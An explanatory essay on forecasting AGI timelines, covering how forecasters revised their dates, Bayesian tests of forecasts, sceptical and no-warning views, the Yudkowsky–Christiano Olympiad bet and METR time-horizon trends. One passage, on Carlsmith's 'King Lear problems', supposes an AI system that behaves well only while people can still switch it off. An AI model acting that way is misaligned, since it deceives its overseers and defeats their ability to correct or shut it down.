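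Forecasters with shorter timelines did better a few years later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
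| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Forecasters made their large errors outside the benchmarks, underestimating revenue by nearly half and overestimating public concern about threefold. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. With the correct figure, $6.4 billion, even the forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

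These respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. They had expected models to give little help to people without expertise.

Surveys in 2026 point towards underestimation again. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the successor to the 2025 survey, with questions about benchmarks, revenue and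 public opinion at the end of 2026.

The detailed predictions in *AI 2027* erred the other way, with events moving more slowly than predicted. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its story with what had happened and estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast. By August it put the figure at 70–90%, after removing some older predictions from the comparison. *AI 2027* also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI companies' projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it did.

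So forecasters have tended to underestimate AI, especially those who expected AGI to be far off, though some have made the opposite error. In 2022, Lifland had just cut his median from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks when somebody suggested to him that AGI would also come sooner than people forecast. He replied that a few results shouldn't count for too much, since an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions had found weak evidence that forecasters overestimated progress. He has since moved his median much earlier.

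The inference from benchmarks to AGI is also weaker than it looks. A person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are weak evidence of general ability. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks. Underestimating a test score is a reason to expect higher test scores, but it is a reason to expect AGI sooner only if one assumes that test scores track progress toward AGI.

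Surveying the same people repeatedly at least ensures that the average doesn't shift because different people answered. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. But in response to the same nine months of news, 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by as much.

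The panel also expects AGI much later than Kokotajlo or Lifland does. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expects that agreement around 2050 if it comes before 2100. When the other 20% is included, a rough calculation from the panel's published percentiles puts the date by which agreement is as likely as not in the late 2050s.

### News or rethinking?

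Both statistical tests assume that a forecast changes because of news. Lifland gave reasons for his revisions, and many of them have little to do with events. His forecast fell to 2050 in 2022, which he attributed to benchmark results and to reconsidering his own hesitations. He couldn't remember exactly why he had moved to 2038 by January 2024, though he suspected GPT-4 and Cotra's revised timeline. He moved to 2035 at least partly because he had spent time with people who had shorter timelines. Each of the next four revisions, from the end of 2024 to November 2025, involved results from his own models or corrections to them, sometimes alongside new data.

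The largest example is the December 2025 model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which put the arrival of the superhuman coder three to five years later than its predecessor did, mainly because of better modelling. A reader who saw only the medians might have thought that AI had progressed more slowly in 2025 than the forecasters expected.

The April 2026 revision owed more to news, but it also involved judgement. The AI Futures Project added METR's results for three new models and switched to a new version of METR's measurements. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, partly after re-examining old data points. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about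 six months at his new rate. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the lower requirement could account for more than a third of the shift.

The same evidence can also move one forecaster and not another, depending on what each expected. Wiblin listed the doubling of time horizons every four months as impressive but no reason to update, because it continued a trend he already knew about. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected slower growth, so the same trend shortened their timelines. Wiblin moved his forecast about a year earlier for other reasons, including the arrival of useful agents and the growth of revenue. He also withdrew his January argument that AI was getting better mainly by using more computing power on each answer, which would eventually make it too expensive. A later analysis found that AI's cost had stayed at about 3% of a human's for the same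 tasks, even as the tasks got longer.

### Does the rule apply to thinking?

Conservation of expected evidence doesn't cover a forecaster who finds a bug in her code, because it assumes she already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, including what the code will output. Real people are uncertain about mathematics as well as the world. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the quadrillionth digit of π can reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it's a 7, even though the digit has only one possible value.

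Garrabrant and four colleagues worked out how such probabilities should behave in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat probabilities as prices. A ticket on a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and each day the reasoner sets a price for every ticket while searching for proofs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast algorithm can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited sum. They also built an algorithm that meets this standard, though it is far too slow to use.

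If certain prices kept rising predictably, a trader could buy those tickets early, sell them later and repeat the trick for ever. A logical inductor must therefore remove such patterns, and Garrabrant and his colleagues proved a counterpart of conservation of expected evidence:

$$P_n(\phi) \approx E_n\big[P_m(\phi)\big]$$

Here $P_n(\phi)$ is the probability of statement $\phi$ on day $n$, $P_m(\phi)$ is its probability on a chosen later day $m$, and $E_n$ is the reasoner's expected value on day $n$. The gap between the two sides shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The reasoner can change its probabilities between the two days by calculation alone, without observing anything.

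An ideal forecaster therefore can't expect more thinking to move her forecast, on average, in a known direction. But the theorem describes the long run, and a logical inductor can make predictable mistakes for an arbitrarily long, though finite, time before it learns to avoid them. Lifland has revised his forecast because of rethinking only a handful of times, far too few to tell from the theorem whether any of those revisions was a mistake.

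The rule gives a reason to look for a pattern in past corrections. Fixes to the April 2025 model moved its dates later, and the model that replaced it also gave later dates. But when Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, her median moved about ten years earlier. These cases give no general reason to expect the next correction to lengthen a timeline, although someone who knows a particular model well may have a reason to expect that.

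### Allowing for errors in advance

A forecaster who suspects that her model contains mistakes can include that suspicion in her forecast. Suppose the model gives 40% to AGI by 2030. She thinks there is a 30% chance of an undiscovered error whose correction would lower the figure to 20%, a 10% chance of one whose correction would raise it to 60%, and a 60% chance of no serious error. Her forecast should be

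$$0.3 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 60\% + 0.6 \times 40\% = 36\%$$

If someone then finds the error that lowers the model's figure by 20 points, to 20%, her forecast should fall by 16 points.

Lifland made this kind of allowance twice. In April 2025 a version of the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he said 2030. The replacement model gave about 2032. If that is nearer the truth, he moved in the right direction and covered roughly half the gap between the two models' dates. In December 2025 he again put his date later than the model's, but he said that undiscovered mistakes called for a smaller allowance because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

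An allowance for model error needs a reason for its direction. If an error is equally likely to have doubled or halved a four-year wait, the true wait is two years or eight. The average rises to five years, but the true wait is still equally likely to be shorter or longer than four, so the error gives no reason to move a median. Lifland's later date therefore depends on a belief that mistakes in such models tend to make the predicted arrival of AI too early, and his main evidence is the April 2025 model. For AGI itself he adjusted in the opposite direction, putting his January 2026 median a year and a half earlier than the model's. There he could point to a specific omission, since the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy.

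Kokotajlo set his dates a year later than the model's and spread his probability more widely, with 9% on things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and 6% on there still being no AGI in 2050. Brendan Halstead, who joined the August 2026 forecast, thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Correcting an error can lower a 90% forecast much more than it can raise it, so he could make this change without believing that modellers are usually too optimistic.

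## Can a view that expects no early signs be tested in advance?

Most of the forecasters in the last section changed their dates when AI did better or worse than they expected. Two groups think such results should usually change a forecast very little. One holds that AGI may arrive with hardly any warning, so a quiet year should not reassure us. The other considers present achievements weak evidence about AGI, even when they are impressive. Both give most AI news a likelihood ratio close to one, which means it carries almost no information about AGI. That can be correct, just as past tosses of a coin known to be fair don't help predict the next one. But each group then has to treat good and bad news alike, and we can ask what it would accept as evidence against its view.

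### The case for expecting no warning

The best-known argument comes from Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill in questionnaires while the room filled with smoke. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by letting everyone know at once that it is acceptable to leave. He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm, because people will always be able to dispute whatever signs appear.

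Yudkowsky supports this with two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Outsiders have even less chance of seeing an invention coming, because its date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most people in a field know much less. Researchers also judge the distance to AGI by how hard their current work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Yet Yudkowsky estimated that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012.

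In Bayesian terms, Yudkowsky is arguing that experts are about as likely to feel that AGI is far off when it is near as when it is far. Two anecdotes cannot establish that. He picked cases in which the inventors were wrong, and he grants that other people said "decades" when flight really was decades away. To estimate the likelihood ratio, we would need to know how often inventors felt this way when success was near and when it was far off.

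He also cites a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Respondents who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Those who were asked when every occupation could be fully automated gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that respondents had no model behind their numbers. The second group had first estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs, and a reader of the essay suggested that the gap could also be explained by their spacing out their answers to stay consistent.

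Yudkowsky's best argument is a challenge to people who are sure that AGI is far away. At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other chose Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, and said that accuracy would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. A few months later it had reached about 70%, so the prediction still held, but by a much smaller margin.

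Yudkowsky reasons that anyone who knows what AI cannot do in ten years must also know of some weaker things it cannot do in two. A sceptic can, without contradiction, name only AGI as something AI cannot do in two years, but that gives us nothing to check before AGI arrives. If they also rule out a more modest feat, we can find out sooner if they are wrong.

### What would count against it?

Yudkowsky's firmest prediction is that no sign before AGI will convince everybody. Broad agreement that AGI was close, reached years before it arrived, would refute this. But people disagree about most things, so continued disagreement is almost as likely if he is wrong, and is therefore only weak evidence for his view.

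He also put "a significant chunk of probability mass" on a more extreme scenario, in which outsiders see little until the end, as most of the world saw little of the atomic bomb project before Hiroshima. Events have counted against this scenario, because AI companies have released their systems to the public since 2022 and many forecasters have moved their dates much earlier in response.

Carlsmith objects to a habit he has noticed among people who worry about AI. In 2018 he overheard one of them say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern "but only a priori arguments for comfort", meaning arguments that don't rest on observation. They were discussing whether AI systems might develop dangerous goals of their own, but someone could treat evidence about the date of AGI the same way. Doing so would violate conservation of expected evidence, which requires that if an early sign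 would raise a forecaster's probability, its absence must lower that probability.

The fall can be small, though. Missing the long-shot milestone from earlier (15% likely if AGI is coming by 2030, 5% likely if it isn't) took the forecaster only from 50% to 47%. Someone who expects few signs can therefore stay almost as worried after a quiet year. But small falls add up. If she watches ten such milestones, independent of each other once we fix whether AGI is coming by 2030, and all ten fail, her odds shrink by a factor of

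$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.95}\right)^{10} \approx 0.33$$

and her probability drops to about 25%. She cannot remain at 50% throughout.

Carlsmith concedes that some dangers give no early sign. He calls them "King Lear problems", after the king who learned what his daughters thought of him only after he had given them his kingdom. An AI system that behaved well only while people could still switch it off would be one example, and its earlier good behaviour would be almost no evidence that it was safe. But Lear's daughters had a reason to flatter him, and a person who says that a particular sign will be missing should likewise be able to explain why. Carlsmith adds that not every danger is like this, and that people should expect clues and search hard for them.

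Sceptics also complain that a theory of sudden takeoff fits any level of AI performance today, and that people already held such theories before ChatGPT and before AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. This complaint is fair if we consider only what outsiders can see, but insiders can see more. Three months before Fermi achieved a nuclear chain reaction, he no longer thought it was decades away, because by then he was following all the work.

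In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra describes a version of the no-warning view that people with the right access could test. She worries that AI companies will use their systems mainly to speed up their own research, so the rest of the world notices the effects late and all at once. She would look for signs inside the companies by running trials of how much AI raises staff productivity, tracking how people use it, and checking whether they let it make purchasing decisions, move large sums of money or lead teams. If inspectors had full access for years and saw no such signs while the companies' systems kept improving, her version would lose support.

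### The case for discounting achievements

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Developers first create a new ability, then companies build products around it, then people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Faster progress at the first stage does little to speed up the later ones. For example, almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

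Some readers had moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told them that this was a mistake, and that a breakthrough announced the next day would be no reason to move away from the view. Unlike the person Carlsmith overheard, they treat good and bad news alike.

However, a claim about how slowly AI will change society doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. To connect the two, they need to show that AI's successes so far are a poor measure of its ability to do real work. They argue that a system can beat every human on a software benchmark and still be unable to do a software engineer's job. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan adds that mistakes in the real world can be expensive. A shopping agent that buys the wrong thing does more damage than a research tool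 that writes a flawed summary. He expects AI to learn to avoid such mistakes mostly by working inside real organisations, which takes time.

Other sceptics rely more on what AI cannot do. In 2025, one forum writer argued that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The evidence included AI's everyday mistakes, its small effect on productivity, and its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. At the time, most models scored zero and the best scored under 5%. The writer said in advance that a high score within a few years would show some progress towards AGI, that continued failure would show a lack of it, and that no score could prove that a system was AGI. Models have since scored far higher, so by the writer's own standard AI has moved closer to AGI.

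### What would change the sceptics' minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor have named several observations that would count against their view. Narayanan gave some in his conversation with Cotra, and others appear in the guide. The last comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that the two published in Asterisk in November 2025 with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others.

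| Observation | Response stated in advance |
|---|---|
| By 2026, a general assistant handles email and books flights well enough that people want to use it | A "big shift" in how fast Narayanan expects AI to affect the world |
| Developers create a real-world skill, such as wedding planning, almost entirely in the lab | Among the most convincing evidence against Narayanan's claim that AI must learn in the real world |
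| AI companies let AI make decisions across most of their work | Narayanan would substantially change his views |
| AI systems improve their own design in a self-reinforcing loop | Narayanan and Kapoor are more likely to be wrong |
| AI clearly beats trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events | One of their specific predictions has failed |
| Developers build and deploy full AGI within ten years | Their view has failed or is no longer useful |

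Cotra suggested the third observation herself, so she and Narayanan agree on an observation that would bring his view closer to hers. Few disagreements about AGI have such a test, but this one requires AI companies to disclose how they use their own systems.

These commitments have weaknesses. *AI as Normal Technology* describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome but gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much each observation should change their view. Narayanan prefers to compare whole worldviews against a collection of indicators and let people judge which fits better, but people can easily adjust such judgements to suit what happened. The last test also depends on the definition of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AGI a property of a system together with its surroundings, so a system that matched people at everything in a laboratory might not qualify.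 They have also said that people may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether someone has built AGI.

The forecasting prediction is more precise. A clear win for AI over a team of trained forecasters would refute it, but a tie would not. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about persuasion, limited to getting people to act against their own interests, so an experiment in which AI changes people's opinions would not test it. They set these terms in 2025, so they can hold critics to them without changing the standard.

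Some evidence that seems to favour one side was expected by both. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs because American unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was about average. But Kokotajlo and Lifland had already signed a statement that AI would be a normal technology until shortly before full AGI. Ordinary employment figures in 2026 were therefore likely on either view, so they are only weak evidence for one over the other.

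The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from both camps looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none. Both camps expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. But they disagree about what high scores would mean. Kokotajlo and Lifland think some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

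### Narrowing a claim or moving the standard

AI enthusiasts have long complained that as soon as a machine can do something, critics stop calling it intelligent. Yudkowsky partly defends the critics, arguing that nobody knows beforehand which difficult-looking tasks have shortcuts, and that machines' first impressive feats tend to be on tasks that have them. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its design mostly showed that a computer could play chess without general methods. AlphaGo used more general methods, and Yudkowsky concluded that existing techniques would go further than he had expected.

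His reasoning is legitimate because it depends on how each program worked. Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance that AI methods have become general enough to win a certain game, and an independent 10% chance that the game has a shortcut. Either would be enough for a win, so the probability of a win is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 28\%$. When a program wins, her probability that general methods exist rises to $0.2/0.28 \approx 71\%$. If she then examines the program and finds a shortcut, she should return to 20%, and if she can rule one out, she should go to 100%. But if she returns to 20% without looking, just because a machine has won, she has changed her standard.

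Kapoor and Narayanan examined Google's May 2026 announcement that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. With three colleagues, they pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that simple operating systems are common student projects with code available online, and that Google had released neither the agents' code nor the logs. Google could answer each of these objections by publishing more. They also accepted the announcement as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

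A feat can also be stronger evidence of general ability if someone named it beforehand. Suppose ten famous problems each have an independent 10% chance of having a shortcut that AI could find without general ability. There is then a 65% chance that at least one does. Even if general ability would certainly solve one of the ten, learning that some famous problem has been solved gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 in favour of general ability. If people had named one particular problem in advance, the ratio could be as high as 10.

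Yudkowsky made this argument in November 2026, when the AI system Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities around the proof-checking language Lean have verified the proof. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this challenge in advance as a warning sign more often than any other, so AI could not simply have solved whichever problem happened to be easy for it. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

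In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had given a convincing account of a fire alarm for AGI, and his essay did not mention the Riemann hypothesis. The two positions are compatible if the proof is evidence that AGI is approaching but falls short of an alarm. He still gives no date, and says only that the same methods should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. But if the proof raised his probability of AGI in the near future, each earlier year without such a proof should have lowered that probability slightly.

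Some sceptics dismissed the proofs. Stewartson (2026), in the polemical newsletter post *Mathocalypse*, describes them as brute force, with thousands of chatbots trying combinations of known ideas until one works. If that were true, it would be a good reason to discount them, but blind search cannot find long proofs. With 100 options at each of 50 steps, there are $10^{100}$ sequences to try, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Something must have guided the search, and calling it brute force doesn't explain what that was.

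Narayanan had given a better reason eighteen months earlier, when he told Cotra that the new reasoning models were good in domains with clear correct answers but not in others. Mathematics is an extreme case, since a computer can check a proof line by line. Someone who held this view in 2025 can discount the proofs now without changing their standard, provided they would give more weight to similar success in work without clear correct answers.

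The joint statement is harder to defend. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Whether the recent proofs contradict this depends on whether mathematics is a science and whether an AI that works with a mathematician is independent. The statement settles neither question, and anyone who settles them now knows which answers would save the prediction.

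### The Olympiad disagreement

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, looked for a disagreement that events would settle within a few years. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano later treated this as 16%.

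On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet access, and proofs written in ordinary language. Before the results came out, one of the two men posted terms for conceding the bet on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The terms allowed ordinary-language proofs but required fully correct answers to enough problems for a gold medal. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

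The likelihood ratios for the two possible outcomes were

$$\frac{P_Y(\text{gold})}{P_C(\text{gold})} = \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 \qquad \frac{P_C(\text{no gold})}{P_Y(\text{no gold})} = \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 1.1$$

where $P_Y$ is Yudkowsky's probability and $P_C$ is Christiano's. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky's view of the question 67%. Without a gold medal, she would have moved only to 52% in favour of Christiano's. As Christiano put it, Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit of credit, and he himself stood to gain an eighth of a bit.

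One bit may be too large an update. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had studied the question for long, and one reader thought that the result should shift their relative credibility by only about 5%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much. Both men also gave a gold medal a low probability. In early 2022 a trader on the prediction market pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, which was still two and a half times Yudkowsky's probability. The result therefore favours the market's forecast over both of theirs, and Yudkowsky's over Christiano's.

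Christiano also wrote down what a gold medal would do to his timeline. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which implies that he considered a gold medal twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by then. He gave no figure for the opposite case, but conservation of expected evidence supplies it:

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.08 \times 0.40}{0.92} \approx 23.7\%$$

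Four contests without a gold medal should therefore have lowered the probability of short timelines by only about one percentage point. He added that he would update less if AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. This happened in 2025, when the systems solved five of the six problems but missed the hardest.

He also listed larger questions on which the result would provide little evidence. One was whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, because automated theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate. Another was whether progress is smooth in fields that attract heavy investment, because this field had attracted little. Yet the smoothness of AI progress was one of the main things the two men disagreed about.

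Before the contests, the bet promised very little information. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the expected weight of evidence in his favour was

$$0.16 \times 1 - 0.84 \times 0.131 \approx 0.05 \text{ bits}$$

At that rate, it would take nearly ninety independent bets of the same kind for the expected weight of evidence to reach odds of 20 to 1. Christiano wanted more bets, but he and Yudkowsky could not find another clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

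## How can a timeline model be built so that evidence can count against it?

Yudkowsky and Christiano learned little from their Olympiad bet because it covered only one question and both considered a gold medal unlikely. A modeller can learn more by choosing many questions whose answers bear on the date of AGI and stating in advance how each answer would change her forecast.

### Likelihoods and conditional forecasts

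A forecaster starts with a list of dated milestones. For each one, she writes down how likely it is if AGI arrives by her deadline and how likely it is if AGI doesn't. Together with her current forecast, these two probabilities determine what her new forecast should be if the milestone is met and if it is missed. She can also publish these new forecasts in advance as conditional forecasts, which state what a forecast will become if a named event does or doesn't happen.

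Conditional forecasts are easier to read than likelihoods and contain the same information. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to AGI by the end of 2030. She says that a test result due within weeks would take her to 55% if it is positive and to 30% if it is negative. By conservation of expected evidence, her probability of a positive result must be

$$\frac{40-30}{55-30} = 40\%$$

and Bayes' rule then shows that she thinks a positive result is 55% likely if AGI is coming by 2030 and 30% likely if it isn't. If she had said 55% and 38%, the implied chance of a positive result would be only 12%, so she couldn't also tell an interviewer that she expected one.

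For milestones further off, the forecaster has to account for the drop in her forecast as time passes without AGI. With a constant hazard rate, a 40% chance at the start of 2027 of AGI by the end of 2030 falls to 32% after one year without AGI, 23% after two and 12% after three. If a milestone due in December 2027 is not reached and she then announces a new forecast of 32%, she has given the miss no weight, because the passage of time alone would have lowered her forecast that far. Readers can check this if she publishes in advance the curve her forecast will follow if there is no other evidence.

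People can make similar commitments about someone else's forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of its main predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. The scorecard also states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

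### Definitions, past data and a log of revisions

A milestone needs a named measurer, a version of the test and a rule for what happens if the measurements stop. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, the group doesn't try to test every model, and in May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Forecasting the longest horizon METR has published is therefore different from forecasting the longest horizon of any model. An informal poll of METR's staff about the end of 2026 was conditional on METR still reporting something comparable. On average, the staff gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours.

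Running a model on past data can expose mistakes early, as it did when titotal ran the AI 2027 model backwards. Past data can also rule out some growth curves. In March 2025 METR compared three shapes for the growth of time horizons since 2019, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But past data cannot rule out a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR found no sign of levelling off, and small changes in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Modellers also already know the past data, so they can choose a formula that fits it without predicting anything.

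Interim predictions avoid that problem. A modeller should compare the predictions' scores with those of a simple rule, such as "the current trend continues", because a complicated model that does no better than the rule has added no predictive accuracy over that period.

Finally, the forecaster should keep a log that separates the effects of new data from the effects of changes to the model. Suppose her median is 2032, and after new data arrives she rebuilds the model and gets 2034. If she also runs the old model on the new data and gets 2031, she can record that the data moved her median one year earlier and the rebuilding moved it three years later. The AI Futures Project listed the reasons for its April 2026 revision, but running the old model on the new data would also have shown how much each one mattered.

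### Betting against a forecaster

Once we have a list of predictions, we need a way to combine their results. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2023) tests a forecaster by imagining a sceptic who bets against him. The forecaster sets a price for a ticket on each possible future. The sceptic starts with one unit of money and may never risk more than he has. He buys whatever tickets he likes and can sell them at the forecaster's new prices when the forecast changes. If he ends up with many times his starting money, the forecasts fit reality poorly.

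The sceptic's money over time is called a test martingale because, if the forecaster's prices are right, its expected next value always equals its present value. *Defensive forecasting* explains that the chance of the sceptic ever multiplying his money by $C$ is then at most $1/C$, by the same inequality that limited how far a small probability can be expected to grow. *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) classes a gain of more than about three-fold as substantial evidence against the forecaster, more than ten-fold as strong and more than a hundred-fold as decisive.

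Suppose a forecaster gives each of eight milestones a 30% chance, and the sceptic thinks 60% is right. For each milestone, the sceptic spends 43% of his money on tickets that cost 30 cents and pay a dollar. A success multiplies his money by $0.6/0.3 = 2$, and a failure multiplies it by $0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$. If six of the eight happen, he has

$$2^6 \times 0.57^2 \approx 21$$

times what he started with. If the forecaster had been right about every price, the chance of the sceptic ever doing so well would have been less than 5%. If only two happen, the sceptic is left with 14% of his money. Nobody has to risk real money, since anyone with a rival model can do the calculation. With bets of this size, the sceptic's gain is simply the likelihood ratio between his probabilities and the forecaster's.

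The milestones don't need to be independent, because the forecaster can change his price for each one after seeing the earlier results. A forecaster who learned from three early successes would raise his later prices and stop the sceptic's gains. The sceptic profits steadily only if the forecaster keeps setting prices too low.

The sceptic can also profit before anyone knows when AGI arrives. Lifland's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from about 10% to 20% and then to 50%. A sceptic who bought tickets at the first price and held them would now have five times his money, which counts as substantial evidence on the scale. But he must choose his bets before he sees the revisions. If he searched many forecasters' past records for a price that rose five-fold, we would expect him to find a few even if all the forecasters were rational, so finding one would not test them.

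Vovk's test suits AGI forecasts because it needs very little besides the published numbers. It doesn't require a list of everything the forecaster might learn, which nobody could write for a weather forecaster who uses readings from stations around the world. It also ignores where a revision came from, so it covers forecasters who change their minds by thinking. Because the test is so general, it can't prove that someone is a bad forecaster. Vovk proves that no series of revisions, however strange, gives a sceptic betting against the forecaster a risk-free profit, since some stream of information would have justified it. The sceptic can only show that the forecaster either forecasts badly or has been very unlucky.

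### Two trends in METR's time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when the best model's horizon was about an hour. People disagreed about whether it was doubling every seven months, the trend since 2019, or about every four, as models released since 2024 suggested. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

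Twenty months separate the two readings. We can compare what each trend predicted with the result.

| | Doublings in 20 months | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 2.86 | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 5.00 | 32 hours |
| Observed | 4.75 | 27 hours |

The observed value is 1.90 doublings above the slower prediction and 0.25 below the faster one. Neither trend predicts the reading exactly, so we have to say how large an error we expect. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. The likelihood ratio in favour of the faster trend is then

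$$\exp\left(\frac{1.90^2 - 0.25^2}{2}\right) \approx 5.9$$

Someone who gave the two trends equal odds in March 2025 should now give the faster one about 85%.

By the same calculation, any reading below about 15 hours (3.93 doublings), the halfway point between the two predictions, would have counted against the faster trend. A reading of exactly 7 hours would have favoured the slower trend by ten to one, leaving the faster trend with a probability of 9%. A forecaster could have published this whole calculation in March 2025.

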